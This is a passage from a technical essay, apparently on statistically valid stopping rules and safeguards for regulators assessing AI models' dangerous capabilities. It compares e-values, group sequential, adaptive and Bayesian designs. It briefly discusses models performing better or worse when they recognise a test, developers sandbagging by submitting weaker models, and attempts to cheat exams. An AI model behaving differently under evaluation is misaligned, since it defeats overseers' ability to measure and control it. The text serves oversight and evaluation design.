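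3. Simulate the test a few thousand times at the planning rate, and record when each run first reaches 1/α. The point by which 80% or 90% of the runs have done so is the maximum to set aside. As a first guess, take the size of the ordinary test and add 40%.
4. Repeat the simulation with less favorable true rates. The bet planned for 10% clears a model at 15% within 115 tasks only about 28% of the time. If the developer thinks 15% is plausible, the assessor should use a more cautious bet and reserve several hundred tasks.
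5. Simulate a model at the threshold as well, because such a model will usually consume the whole reserve.

A second bet that ends hopeless tests, like the one in the exam for agent skills, can reduce the number of samples used in the last step. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials of a treatment that improved the response rate by 3 percentage points, when doctors would care only about an improvement of at least 10. With up to 300 patients per arm, a bet against "at least 10 points" ended 53.5% of the trials early, at a median of 108 pairs of patients. Stopping when the upper end of a 95% confidence sequence fell below 10 points ended only 14.2% early. The difference is partly due to the bet's looser error level of 10%. An assessor can accept a looser level here because this bet can't clear a dangerous model.

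The developer can also extend the reserve later. If the e-value is 12 after the last reserved task, a model at 10% needs only about 14 more tasks on average. The assessor should still write the maximum into the agreement, next to the default for an undecided result.

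## Choosing between anytime-valid, group sequential and Bayesian designs

Each design keeps the rate of false clearances at or below 5% only if certain assumptions about the test hold, and designs that rely on more assumptions usually have more power. A regulator can therefore choose a design based on which assumptions it can verify.

If the regulator can establish that nobody could have changed the number of tasks, an ordinary test is enough. If it can verify a schedule of looks at the results, it can use a group sequential design. If it can verify only the maximum number of tasks, it can use a test that tracks the conditional probability of clearance, as in the last section. If the developer can extend testing indefinitely, the regulator needs an anytime-valid test and a complete register of runs, because no design bounds the error without that register.

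### Group sequential designs

In a group sequential design, the assessor decides before testing starts when she will look at the results and how many successes she will allow at each look and still clear the model. Suppose she plans to look after 50 tasks and after 100. She clears the model at the first look if it has 3 or fewer successes, and at the second if it has 13 or fewer in total.

A model exactly at the 20% threshold passes at the first look 0.57% of the time and only at the second look 4.34% of the time, so the false clearance rate is 4.91%.

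The early look doesn't reduce power here, because the final limit is still 13, as in the ordinary 100-task test. The first look uses some of the false clearance allowance that the ordinary test leaves unused. A model with a true rate of 10% passes at the first look 25% of the time, which saves 50 tasks. Allowing 4 successes at the first look would raise the false clearance rate to 5.6%, so the assessor would have to lower the final limit to 12.

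The running e-value has the same limit at task 50 but a stricter one at task 100 (10 successes), because it must also remain valid if the developer checks the results after any other task or continues testing beyond task 100.

Interim looks often can't happen exactly on schedule. The α-spending method, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, therefore fixes a function instead of a list of dates. The function sets how much of the error allowance the test may have used once a given share of the tasks is complete. For example, the assessor could multiply 5% by the cube of that share. Halfway through, this allows 0.625%, which is enough for a limit of 3 successes.

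If the first look is delayed to task 60, the function allows 1.08%. The limit is then 4 successes, which uses 0.39%, because a limit of 5 would use 1.21%. With limits of 4 at task 60 and 13 at task 100, the overall rate is 4.8%. The assessor may move the looks as long as she doesn't base their timing on the results. A developer who watches the scores and asks for a look at a good moment violates this condition. The method also needs a fixed maximum number of tasks, because the share completed can't be calculated without one.

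### Adaptive designs

In an adaptive design, the assessor may redesign the rest of the test after seeing the first results. What she fixes in advance is a conditional error function, A. For each possible first-stage result, A gives the highest false clearance rate that the rest of the test may have. Two conditions keep the overall rate within α:

- If the null hypothesis is true, the average of A over all first-stage results is at most α.
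- Whatever second stage the assessor chooses, its false clearance rate, given the first-stage result, is at most A.

The overall false clearance rate is the average of these conditional rates, so it can't exceed α. The assessor can clear the model immediately if A is 1, but the test ends without clearance if A is 0.

One way to get such a function is a combination test, which merges the p-values from separate batches. In Fisher's product test, the assessor might clear the model at once if the first p-value is at most 0.01, and otherwise clear it if the product of the two p-values is at most 0.00868. The first rule uses 1 percentage point of the error allowance, and the second uses 0.00868 × log(1/0.01), or about 4 percentage points. The conditional error after a first p-value P₁ above 0.01 is 0.00868/P₁.

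Suppose the model succeeds on 6 of the first 50 tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.103. The assessor may then test a second batch at a level of 0.00868/0.103, or 8.4%. With 50 more tasks, she could clear the model if it has 5 or fewer successes, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass 62% of the time. She might decide that 62% is too low and run 100 tasks instead. The limit is then 14 successes, and a model with a 10% rate would pass 93% of the time.

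The assessor never has to say what she would have done if the first batch had contained 7 successes. The combination test would therefore have let Grünwald's researchers extend their trial validly, but only if they had adopted it before the first patient. The second p-value also has to be valid given the first batch, so the assessor has to draw new tasks.

A recursive combination test, which Brannath and two colleagues published in 2002, allows more than two stages. The assessor treats everything still to come as the second stage, and can split that stage in two by running another combination test inside it, at level A. She can repeat this as often as she likes, deciding each time whether the next batch will be the last.

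### Adaptive designs as e-values

Statisticians developed adaptive designs and e-values separately. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that the two are formally equivalent. Let ψ be 1 if a two-stage adaptive design ends in clearance and 0 if it doesn't. Then the two e-values are

E₁ = A/α and E₂ = ψ/A.

Under the null hypothesis, A averages at most α, so the expected value of E₁ is at most 1. The chance that ψ is 1, given the first stage, is at most A, so the expected value of E₂ given the first stage is also at most 1. The product E₁E₂ is ψ/α, which at the 5% level is 20 if the model is cleared and 0 otherwise. In the example above, E₁ is 0.084/0.05, or about 1.7, and E₂ is about 12 if the second batch passes and 0 if it fails.

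The conversion also works in the other direction and for any number of stages. Multiplying a running e-value by α, and capping the result at 1, gives a conditional error. An assessor who started with a bet can then stop betting and run one last batch at that level. For example, if she planned the bet for a 10% success rate, 6 successes in 50 tasks give an e-value of about 2.8 and, with α at 5%, a conditional error of 13.9%. If the last batch has 100 tasks, she clears the model on 15 or fewer successes, and a model with a 10% success rate passes 96% of the time.

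If she kept betting through the same 100 tasks, the e-value would finish at 20 or more only if the model succeeded on 12 or fewer. Committing to a last batch raises that limit by three successes, to 15. But, as with any planned final test, she would have nothing to continue with if the model succeeded on 16, whereas betting would leave her an e-value of 0.84.

Brannath and Fischer argue that no test can both reject exactly 5% of the time under the null hypothesis and keep the option of another batch whenever it fails to reject. Under the null, the bettor's expected final money is at most $1. Rejecting exactly 5% of the time at a threshold of $20 uses all of that dollar, because 0.05 × $20 = $1. Every run that rejects must therefore end with exactly $20, and every other run must end with nothing, which leaves no stake for another batch. If some runs ended with $3 instead, that money would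 count toward the $1 average, and fewer than 5% of runs could reach $20.

The choice between an adaptive design and a bet depends largely on whether anyone may want to continue after the planned end. An adaptive design has the advantage of working with standard p-values, and an assessor can use its conditional error directly as the level when sizing the next batch. A bet requires less knowledge of how results behave under the null hypothesis, which helps with graded scores. Its e-value can also be interpreted at levels other than 5%, whereas conditional error is tied to the level chosen at the start.

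Brannath and Fischer also show that recursive combination tests can improve on e-value tests that don't use their full error allowance. This requires the e-values to have a known, continuous distribution in the worst case under the null hypothesis. Pass-or-fail tasks give a known but discrete distribution, so a capability assessor can't apply the result directly.

### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

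A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior over the possible success rates and updates it to a posterior as results arrive. The posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the observed results under each success rate. For a given sequence of results, those probabilities are the same whether the assessor planned to stop at task 100 or stopped because the scores looked good. On this view, known as the Stopping Rule Principle, a regulator who has the results doesn't need to know why testing ended.

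*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) relies on this principle. Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and his software package, optstop, ends language model evaluations early. It computes a credible interval (97% by default), which is a range that contains the true rate with a stated posterior probability, and ends the evaluation once that interval is narrow enough. If the target width is 5 percentage points, the interval at stopping extends about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. A second rule can end the test if the interval stops narrowing before it reaches the target width.

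Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. In each, he planned 10 attempts at about 200 questions. Stopping early cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%, with the smallest average reduction for pass-or-fail scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. He expects smaller reductions for evaluations with fewer questions or attempts.

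These results support using optstop to estimate average performance from shorter runs. They are weaker evidence for using it to clear a model, because the experiment compared short runs with long ones and did not measure how often a model at a threshold would pass. In a simulation of the pass-or-fail method, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states that the package guarantees the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true value.

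To guard against missing rare successes, the package delays stopping when estimated performance falls below 1% by treating the interval as five times wider than it is. This would help a regulator with a threshold near zero but would not affect a model scoring between 10% and 20%.

### Why a posterior cut-off can fail

A Bayesian rule for clearance would more naturally use the posterior probability that the model's success rate is below the threshold. Suppose the assessor gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 100%, checks after each task, and clears the model when the posterior probability of a rate below 20% reaches 95%. After 13 failures in a row, that probability is 95.6%, and she clears the model. But a model with a success rate of exactly 20% fails its first 13 tasks 5.5% of the time, so the false clearance rate is already above 5%, and further tasks raise it. If there is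 no maximum number of tasks, such a model is certain to pass eventually, as it is with an ordinary p-value checked after each task.

A Bayesian can reply that this is the wrong error rate to look at. If the true rates of submitted models follow the prior distribution, then at most 5% of the cleared models are at or above the threshold, no matter when testing stops. A model at exactly 20% may pass often, but such models are rare under the prior.

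This reply is sound if the prior is right, but a regulator has particular reason to doubt the prior. Developers choose which models to submit and may adjust a model until it seems likely to pass, which would leave many models near the threshold. The reply also assumes that the decision to stop depends only on results the assessor has seen. If a developer stops because of its own private tests, the posterior doesn't account for what those tests showed.

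Sokolova and Sokolov measured the problem in the same simulated trial they used to compare e-values with group sequential designs. With 20 looks and a posterior cut-off of 0.975, the false positive rate was about 13.5%, against a target of 2.5%. Raising the cut-off to about 0.998 brought the rate down to 2.5%. This calibrated rule had 68.8% power, slightly less than the e-value test. When the treatment worked, the rule stopped after an average of 134 patients per arm, compared with about 140 for the e-value test.

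Calibration corrects the error rate but again requires a planned schedule of looks. The cut-off of 0.998 is correct for 20 looks at that trial's sample sizes, and a different schedule would need a different cut-off. The regulator must therefore verify everything it would for a group sequential design, plus the prior and the simulation.

Trial statisticians often use Bayesian probabilities to decide whether continuing a trial is worthwhile. They calculate the predictive probability that the trial will succeed, averaged over the posterior. The cancer trial CALGB 49907 stopped at 633 patients, out of a possible 1,800, when the predictive probability of a meaningful answer passed 80%. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest using Bayesian rules for such decisions while running an e-value in parallel to control the error rate. An assessor could likewise use the posterior to guide the budget and the e-value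 to decide clearance.

### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators accept early stopping and other adaptations but expect them to be planned in advance. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs requires methods that control Type I error prospectively and protect the trial's integrity. The two argue that e-values meet the first requirement by construction, but acknowledge that regulators have little experience with them. They advise presenting an e-value test as a planned sequential analysis that does not need a schedule.

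The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, is drafting guidance on adaptive trials. The draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers only changes that the protocol describes before the trial begins. It excludes unplanned changes, even those an independent monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results. It therefore does not cover an extension first considered midway through a trial, which anytime-valid methods handle well. The draft takes no position on particular statistical methods, including e-values.

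For designs within its scope, the draft asks for several things that a capability regulator could copy:

- Companies should set stopping boundaries in advance that control Type I error, though the timing of looks may shift slightly.
- If the sample size can change, they should specify its minimum and maximum and the rule they expect to follow. ICH warns that changing the sample size after seeing the estimated effect, then using an ordinary analysis, can more than double the Type I error rate.
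- Rules for abandoning a hopeless trial should be nonbinding, so that ignoring them doesn't raise the error rate. The second bet in the capability test already has this property.
- Estimates should correct for the bias that early stopping creates.

ICH also wants people outside the company to review the interim results, because knowing them can change how a trial is run in ways that no analysis can correct. Even a revised sample size can reveal the results to someone who knows the rule used to revise it. Statistical error bounds don't address this risk. An e-value stays valid when the developer watches it, but only if watching doesn't lead anyone to change the tasks or the way the model attempts them.

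The ICH Assembly endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025. Patra and Jha, whose review runs to October 2026, still describe it as a draft, and it does not replace national guidance in the meantime. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, February 2026) reported that companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one.

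The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026) covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, it lets a company justify its criterion for success by calibrating the criterion to a Type I error rate, interpreting the posterior directly, or weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each decision. Interpreting the posterior directly could allow a posterior cut-off without a bound on false positives.

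The FDA's openness to Bayesian methods is a weak precedent for capability tests. In its announcement, the FDA said these methods may be especially valuable for rare and pediatric diseases, which have few patients to study. An assessor who can generate another thousand tasks has less need to rely on a prior. The regulator would also have to agree on a prior with a developer who has an interest in a favorable one.

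### Trials that nobody coordinated

All the plans above cover a single study. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used e-values to combine seven clinical trials while the trials were still running. They called this an ALL-IN meta-analysis, short for "Anytime Live and Leading Interim".

An ordinary meta-analysis treats the number and size of the trials as fixed, although early results often influence both. Group sequential methods can't easily correct for this, because they need a stopping rule that covers every trial from the start. Nobody had the authority to impose one on trials that different groups had already begun.

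In the ALL-IN analysis, the trials could instead contribute running e-values for the same null hypothesis, that the treatment has no effect. The e-value changes with each new case, meaning a participant who has the outcome being studied, such as an infection. Suppose 100 people in each group are still at risk. If the treatment does nothing, the next case is equally likely to come from either group. If the treatment halves the risk at each moment, the next case has a two-thirds chance of coming from the control group. A case in the control group therefore multiplies the e-value by (2/3)/(1/2), or 1.33, and a case in the treatment group multiplies it by 0.67. These factors change with the number of people still at risk in each group.

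The product rule let the analysts multiply the e-values across trials at any time, even when some trials were unfinished. This is optional continuation across a series of studies with no common owner and no planned end.

Several assessors could test one AI model in the same way, each with its own budget and schedule. As with reruns, combining their results would require them all to test the same version against the same threshold, use new tasks, and report every run.

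### What the regulator has to police

The table assumes that the regulator has a complete register of runs and that the assessor draws new tasks at random.

| Design | What the regulator must also verify | More tasks after an unsuccessful planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The number of tasks, and that nobody could have changed it in response to the results | Not valid |
| Group sequential, fixed looks | The number and timing of looks, the limit at each, and the maximum number of tasks | Not valid |
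| Group sequential, α-spending | The spending function, the maximum, and that the results did not influence when looks happened | Not valid |
| Conditional probability of clearance | The maximum, the final decision rule, and the probability at which testing may stop | Not valid |
| Adaptive design with a combination test | The combination rule before the first batch, and the plan for each batch before it starts | Valid only if agreed before the last batch starts |
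| Bayesian, calibrated cut-off | The prior, the looks, the maximum, and the simulation that set the cut-off | Not valid |
| Bayesian, uncalibrated cut-off | The prior, and that only the reported results influenced stopping | Allowed, but with no bound on false clearances at the threshold |
| Anytime-valid test | The betting rule, fixed before each result it applies to | Valid |

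## What the regulator must still control

An anytime-valid test protects only against a developer stopping or continuing because of the results so far. A developer who runs the test on its own computers can also leave runs out, train on the tasks, change the model halfway or test it badly. Any of these can push the running e-value above 20 for a dangerous model, even if every number in the report is correct.

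### Runs that nobody reports

Dropping a bad run invalidates the 5% limit on false clearances. The assessor's report does not reveal the omission, because the remaining transcripts are genuine.

A developer's private tests don't by themselves make an assessment less reliable. Suppose a developer tries a model on thousands of its own tasks before asking for an assessment. If the model's true success rate is 20% or more, an assessment on new tasks still clears it at most 5% of the time, whatever the developer learned beforehand. That limit can be exceeded if the developer decides afterwards which of its runs was official. The regulator therefore doesn't need to see every internal experiment, but it does need to know which runs are official before they begin.

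A public log can provide this. In Chettupalli and Dingari's exam for agent skills, the assessor has to publish an entry before the tasks exist, and nobody can delete it. An entry without a result stays visible, so the registry can count abandoned exams as attempts. For reruns of an unchanged model, a regulator could also count every task that started but has no result as a success, so that a developer would never gain by losing results on purpose. In the running example, ten lost results would then divide the e-value by 1,024, and a model with a 10% success rate would need about 190 further tasks to make up the loss.

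Existing evaluation records often don't let an outsider check a published claim. Inspect is a framework for running AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs, and Inspect Evals is a community collection of tests for it. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) took 124 evaluations from the collection and tried to reconstruct a published claim for each from the stored evidence. They succeeded with 14. The most common obstacles were evidence not linked to the published claim (47 cases), missing results for the systems under comparison (35) and missing grader decisions (9). Rerunning an evaluation doesn't fill these gaps, because it produces new results. The collection serves researchers more than regulators, but Inspect already has detailed logging, so good software alone evidently doesn't produce a record that an outsider can check.

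### Stopping on information outside the record

Every e-process is built for a particular record of information, called a filtration. Its guarantee covers stopping rules that use only that record. In the running example, the record is the list of results so far.

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same task, and the developer secretly runs each task one step ahead of the assessor. It ends the test whenever the next result would be a success, so every recorded result is a failure. For a model at the 20% threshold, the chance of exactly k failures before the first success is 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ, and the e-value is then 1.125ᵏ. The average e-value when testing stops is therefore

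0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 2,

which is twice the maximum that an e-value may have.

A clearance based on this one run is still safe. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the running e-value ever reaches 20, and the developer can't raise its peak by choosing where to stop. Here the e-value reaches 20 only if the model fails 26 tasks in a row, which happens 0.3% of the time. But the developer can no longer validly multiply the stopped e-value by later ones. If the developer opens a new batch after each stop, and the success it foresaw is recorded in neither batch, the product can only rise. The product passes 20 after 26 recorded failures, so any model that sometimes fails will eventually be cleared.

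Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, prove in general that sequential tests and confidence sequences keep their guarantees when someone uses extra information to decide when to stop, because those guarantees limit the probability of an error. E-processes can lose their guarantee in this case because it limits an expected value instead.

Choe and Ramdas give an example that tests whether a series of yes-or-no results is random. One e-process for this test uses a score derived from each result, and it is valid for stopping rules that use only those scores. Choe and Ramdas stopped it at the first run of five zeros, a pattern visible in the raw results but not in the scores. Over 10,000 simulated runs in which the null hypothesis was true, the stopped e-value averaged 1.39, above the limit of 1 for the expected value of a valid e-value. An analyst could cause this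 error without cheating, just by looking at the raw results when deciding whether to stop.

Choe and Ramdas also give a remedy, called an adjuster, which shrinks the highest value the e-process has reached. One adjuster takes the square root of the peak and subtracts 1, so a peak of 20 counts as only 3.5, and a peak of 441 counts as 20. For a model with a 10% success rate, the e-process would need about 166 tasks to reach 441, compared with 82 to reach 20. Other adjusters shrink very large peaks less, but they prove that, in a formal sense, some such shrinkage is unavoidable. An assessor needs an adjuster only if she wants to carry the evidence into another batch.

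The same problem can arise when an assessor tests several models at once. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) distinguishes the local record of each test from the global record of all of them. If two checkpoints attempt the same tasks and one gets through them faster, its results can help predict the other's. An assessor who stops the slower test because of those results is using the global record, and the slower test's e-process may not be valid for that record. To prevent this, the assessor can give each checkpoint its own random tasks or move both through the same tasks at the same pace.

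An adjuster is a poor substitute for keeping the developer from running ahead at all, and that means keeping the tasks from it.

### Fixing the tasks after freezing the model

A developer who has seen the tasks can train the model to fail them. The sign of this is a higher success rate on new tasks, so detecting it requires testing the model on newly drawn tasks.

Chettupalli and Dingari prevent this with a procedure called commit and reveal. Adapted to a capability test, it works as follows.

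1. The developer freezes the system and publishes a digest of it, a short string that changes if any of the system's files change.
2. The assessor picks a secret number. She publishes a digest of this number together with the settings of the test, including the threshold, the betting rule, the maximum number of tasks and the version of the program that generates them.
3. At a time fixed in step 2, a public service publishes a random number that nobody could have known before. The assessor combines it with her secret to get a seed, and the program generates the tasks from that seed.
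4. She runs the tasks in the order the seed gives and stores every transcript.
5. When the test is over, she reveals the secret. Anyone can then regenerate the tasks, check them against the digests and recompute the e-value.

The developer can't fit the system to the tasks, because it froze the system first. It also can't predict the tasks during the test, because it doesn't know the assessor's secret. The assessor can't pick convenient tasks, because she committed to that secret before the public number existed.

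Verifying an exam takes little compute. In Chettupalli and Dingari's implementation, a laptop verifies an exam with 600 pairs of runs in 0.05 seconds, and the log stores 936 bytes per exam. They also tried to cheat the exam with a skill that contained the answers for 300 public example seeds. The agent, running Claude Haiku 5.5, passed 12 of 191 tasks both with and without the skill, because the exam's tasks came from a seed that didn't exist when they registered the skill.

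The settings in step 2 should include the scoring rule, since choosing it after the results are in can change the conclusion. Qin and Tong illustrate this with AgentDojo, a test of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. Attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini under the published scoring rule. Another documented rule gives 32.0% and 19.7% for the same outcomes, which reverses the order.

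The procedure is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities than to agent skills. It requires a program that can generate hundreds of fresh tasks, but experts may have to write tasks that test dangerous capabilities by hand. The program would also have to stay secret, because a developer who had it could train the model to fail every task the program generates. An assessor with a fixed bank of secret tasks can still publish a digest of the whole bank and use the seed to select tasks from it, but each task is no longer useful once the developer has seen it.

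### Missing results and Pratt's voltmeter

Tests of AI agents often lose results because software crashes or a server refuses requests. Excluding these results is harmless if the reason is unrelated to how the model performed, but otherwise the error bound fails. Suppose a model's true success rate is at the 20% threshold, and someone discards half its successes as software errors. The recorded success rate is then 11%, and the bet in the running example clears the model after about 108 recorded tasks on average. Discarding about a third of the successes is enough to guarantee that the model is eventually cleared.

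The assessor should therefore write the exclusion rule into the committed settings and publish the excluded runs. In one of Chettupalli and Dingari's live exams, errors from an overloaded server removed 230 of 294 pairs of runs. They argue that this slowed the exam but did not invalidate it, because the errors arrived before the model had answered and affected runs with and without the skill equally. A capability test usually has no second set of runs to compare, so it is safer to count every missing result as a success. Each missing result then adds about 19 tasks to the test of a model with a 10% success rate.

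A subtler problem arises when the measuring instrument can cut off some results. John Pratt illustrated it in 1962 with a story that Grünwald retells. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician computes a p-value from her readings. He then notices that her voltmeter can't show high voltages. None of the readings reached its limit, but the p-value is invalid because it must account for readings the meter might have cut off. The engineer says she has a second meter with a higher range and would have used it if necessary, so the p-value is valid after all. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician says he must redo the analysis. She is astonished, since she learned exactly what she would have learned with a working meter.

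Grünwald explains that e-values handle counterfactuals about time, such as whether more data would have come in, but generally not counterfactuals about censoring. So they solve the similar-looking case of the boss who would have extended the trial, but may not solve this one.

Suppose each capability task has five stages worth 0.2 each, and the automatic grader can check only the first three, so no recorded score exceeds 0.6. Consider a model that completes 20% of the tasks in full and gets nowhere on the rest. Its true average score is exactly at the threshold of 0.20, but its average recorded score is 0.12. The bet in the running example then multiplies the bettor's money by an average of

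1 + 0.625 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 1.05

per task, so her money is not an e-value. If a human grader stands ready to mark anything beyond the third stage, the recorded average is 0.20 and the bet is fair. So the validity of the e-value depends on whether the human grader was really available, even in a test where the model never got past the second stage.

Chugg and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses avoids the problem, because results below the cut-off are equally probable with either instrument. They don't know whether e-processes for broader hypotheses can be extended to do the same. Until this is known, an assessor can give full marks to any attempt that reaches the grader's limit, which can only lower the e-value.

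### A model or a baseline that changes

The running e-value remains valid under some changes to the model during the test. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes plain anytime validity, which assumes that the process producing the data stays fixed, from a stricter adaptive form that allows it to change. The betting test has this adaptive validity. If a mid-test update raises the model's success rate from 25% to 30%, the null hypothesis stays true throughout and the 5% bound holds.

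Anytime-valid inference does not prevent a developer from swapping in a weaker model for the test. If a weak version fails the first 26 tasks, the assessor clears the system, correctly concluding that its success rate on those tasks was below 20%. The developer then releases the strong version. A sudden drop in the success rate may reveal a swap made during the test, but there is no such drop if the weak version was used from the start. An assessor who holds the model's files can compare their digest with the published one before and after the test. If she can reach the model only through the developer's servers, she has to trust the developer about which version is running.

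Tests that compare two conditions can also mislead when the conditions are run at different times. Suppose a regulator asks whether a safeguard lowers the success rate, and the assessor compares today's results with the safeguard to last spring's results without it. Any other change to the model or its tools in the meantime then looks like an effect of the safeguard. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated this with a skill that had no effect and a stored baseline from an earlier version of the model. The model had since improved enough to raise a 34% chance of success on a task to 46%. The tests they tried, including the betting test, accepted the useless skill between 65% and 99% of the time. The assessor avoids this by running both conditions at the same time, on the same tasks and in random order.

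They also simulated other departures from the design, running 20,000 exams of a useless skill for each. The table shows how often the skill passed, which should be at most 5% of the time.

| Departure from the design | Betting test | Ordinary fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Model changes mid-exam, with and without the skill | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Model changes mid-exam, only with the skill | 15.5% | 7.3% |
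| 5% of tasks are repeats | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 20% of tasks are repeats | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| 5% of failures with the skill excluded | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 20% of failures with the skill excluded | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Stored baseline from an earlier model | 66.2% | 65.4% |

Small lapses, such as a few repeated tasks discovered afterwards, do little damage here. Most larger lapses hurt both tests, so the damage is not specific to sequential testing. The exception is a change that affects only one side of the comparison, which hurts the betting test more.

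### Performance below the model's best

An e-value is evidence about what the model did under the test's conditions, which can make a dangerous model look weak. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 41% of tasks within five attempts. A test that allows one attempt per task would probably clear this model, but someone trying to misuse it can keep trying.

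Limits on answer length have a similar effect. In one of Chettupalli and Dingari's live exams, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL hit its 16,000-token limit on 35% of a set of mathematics questions. When they gave it a skill they had written to be harmful, with instructions to trust short, incorrect rules, it hit the limit on only 1% of questions and its pass rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. The limit had apparently kept the exam from measuring some of what the model could do.

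Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The e-value can't reveal weak elicitation, which becomes apparent only when somebody tries more attempts, better tools or further training and the success rate rises. The regulator therefore has to set a standard for elicitation effort before the test, based on what a capable misuser could manage, and preferably have somebody other than the developer do the elicitation.

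A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and the stated error level doesn't limit how often a system wrongly passes for this reason. deVadoss calculated the effect on an audit of 400 cases that requires a failure rate below 5%. A system with a true failure rate of 6% passes 0.2% of the time if it never recognises a test. If it fails 60% less often on the cases it recognises, it passes 9% of the time when it recognises half of them and 74% of the time when it recognises them all.

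His remedy is a sealed audit of real requests from the system's users. Before the audit period, the auditor randomly chooses which of the coming requests will count and publishes a digest of that choice. The system handles all requests as usual. Afterwards, independent graders mark the chosen ones, and the auditor reveals the choice so that others can check it against the digest. The system cannot detect which requests are audited, because nothing distinguishes them from the others when it answers.

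A sealed audit also removes the developer's influence over the mix of cases. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, 421 of which had a true failure rate above the limit. In an audit based on the developers' descriptions of their traffic, 0.2% of those 421 were certified when the developers described it honestly, compared with 46% when they could skew the description towards easy cases without penalty.

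For dangerous capabilities, the method has two serious drawbacks. The system has to be in use already, so a sealed audit can't support a first clearance. The audit also has to be very large, because dangerous requests are rare. By deVadoss's calculation, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of requests requires auditing about 31,200 requests, and rarer groups require proportionally more. Sealed audits are better suited to checking safeguards after a limited release.

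### What collusion and false identities still defeat

Commit and reveal assumes an honest assessor. If she leaks her secret number, the developer can work out the tasks before the model attempts them. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest splitting the secret among several independent assessors, or having secure hardware release the seed, but they haven't analysed either. A developer that controls the grading can similarly corrupt a sealed audit.

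The public record does not prove which model produced the transcripts. Anyone can recompute the e-value from the transcripts, but a developer could have taken them from a weaker model. Ruling this out requires hardware that certifies which program it ran, and such hardware has known weaknesses.

A developer can still get around an error budget that covers all versions of a system by posing as somebody new, because each new identity gets a new budget. This is probably a smaller worry for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train, than for a registry open to anyone.

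Honest mistakes also happen, as when Chettupalli and Dingari revealed a committed secret too early in one of their own live studies. They report that it changed no decision.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and a code of practice sets out how. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), following the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

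The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers in many cases to "at least the state of the art" and describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Developers who follow it will therefore test related versions repeatedly and need a rule for combining the results. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) adds that the code requires high scientific and technical rigour, and more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. Deciding whether to test further based on earlier results is called optional continuation. A developer who followed the code and then pooled both rounds in an ordinary test would no longer have a valid p-value.

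The code is more specific about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to use methods that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception" and that match the abilities of potential misusers. Its examples include adjusting computing time, tools and fine-tuning. A demand for rigour could also cover stopping rules and error limits, but a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it does. deVadoss makes a similar complaint about the Act's separate procedure for high-risk systems, which doesn't state what level of confidence a certificate requires, how long it lasts or what share of certified systems may be unacceptable.

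The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

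A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may "rely on implicit assumptions" or "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that separate question difficulty from system ability, and NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This should improve the error bars on a finished benchmark, but ordinary error bars from such a model still assume that the results didn't influence when testing stopped.

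NIST has also started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from models until they are tested. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that handle both images and text. Hiding the data reduces the risk that a model has already seen the tasks, and the same approach would suit dangerous-capability tests.

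The UK AI Security Institute and its researchers have mostly contributed tools, such as Inspect and the early-stopping package optstop, rather than rules. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes that includes the UK's, covers how to run evaluations but excludes "interpretation of results" from its scope. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Regulators will have to write their own rule for turning a series of results into a clearance.

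### Which duties remain

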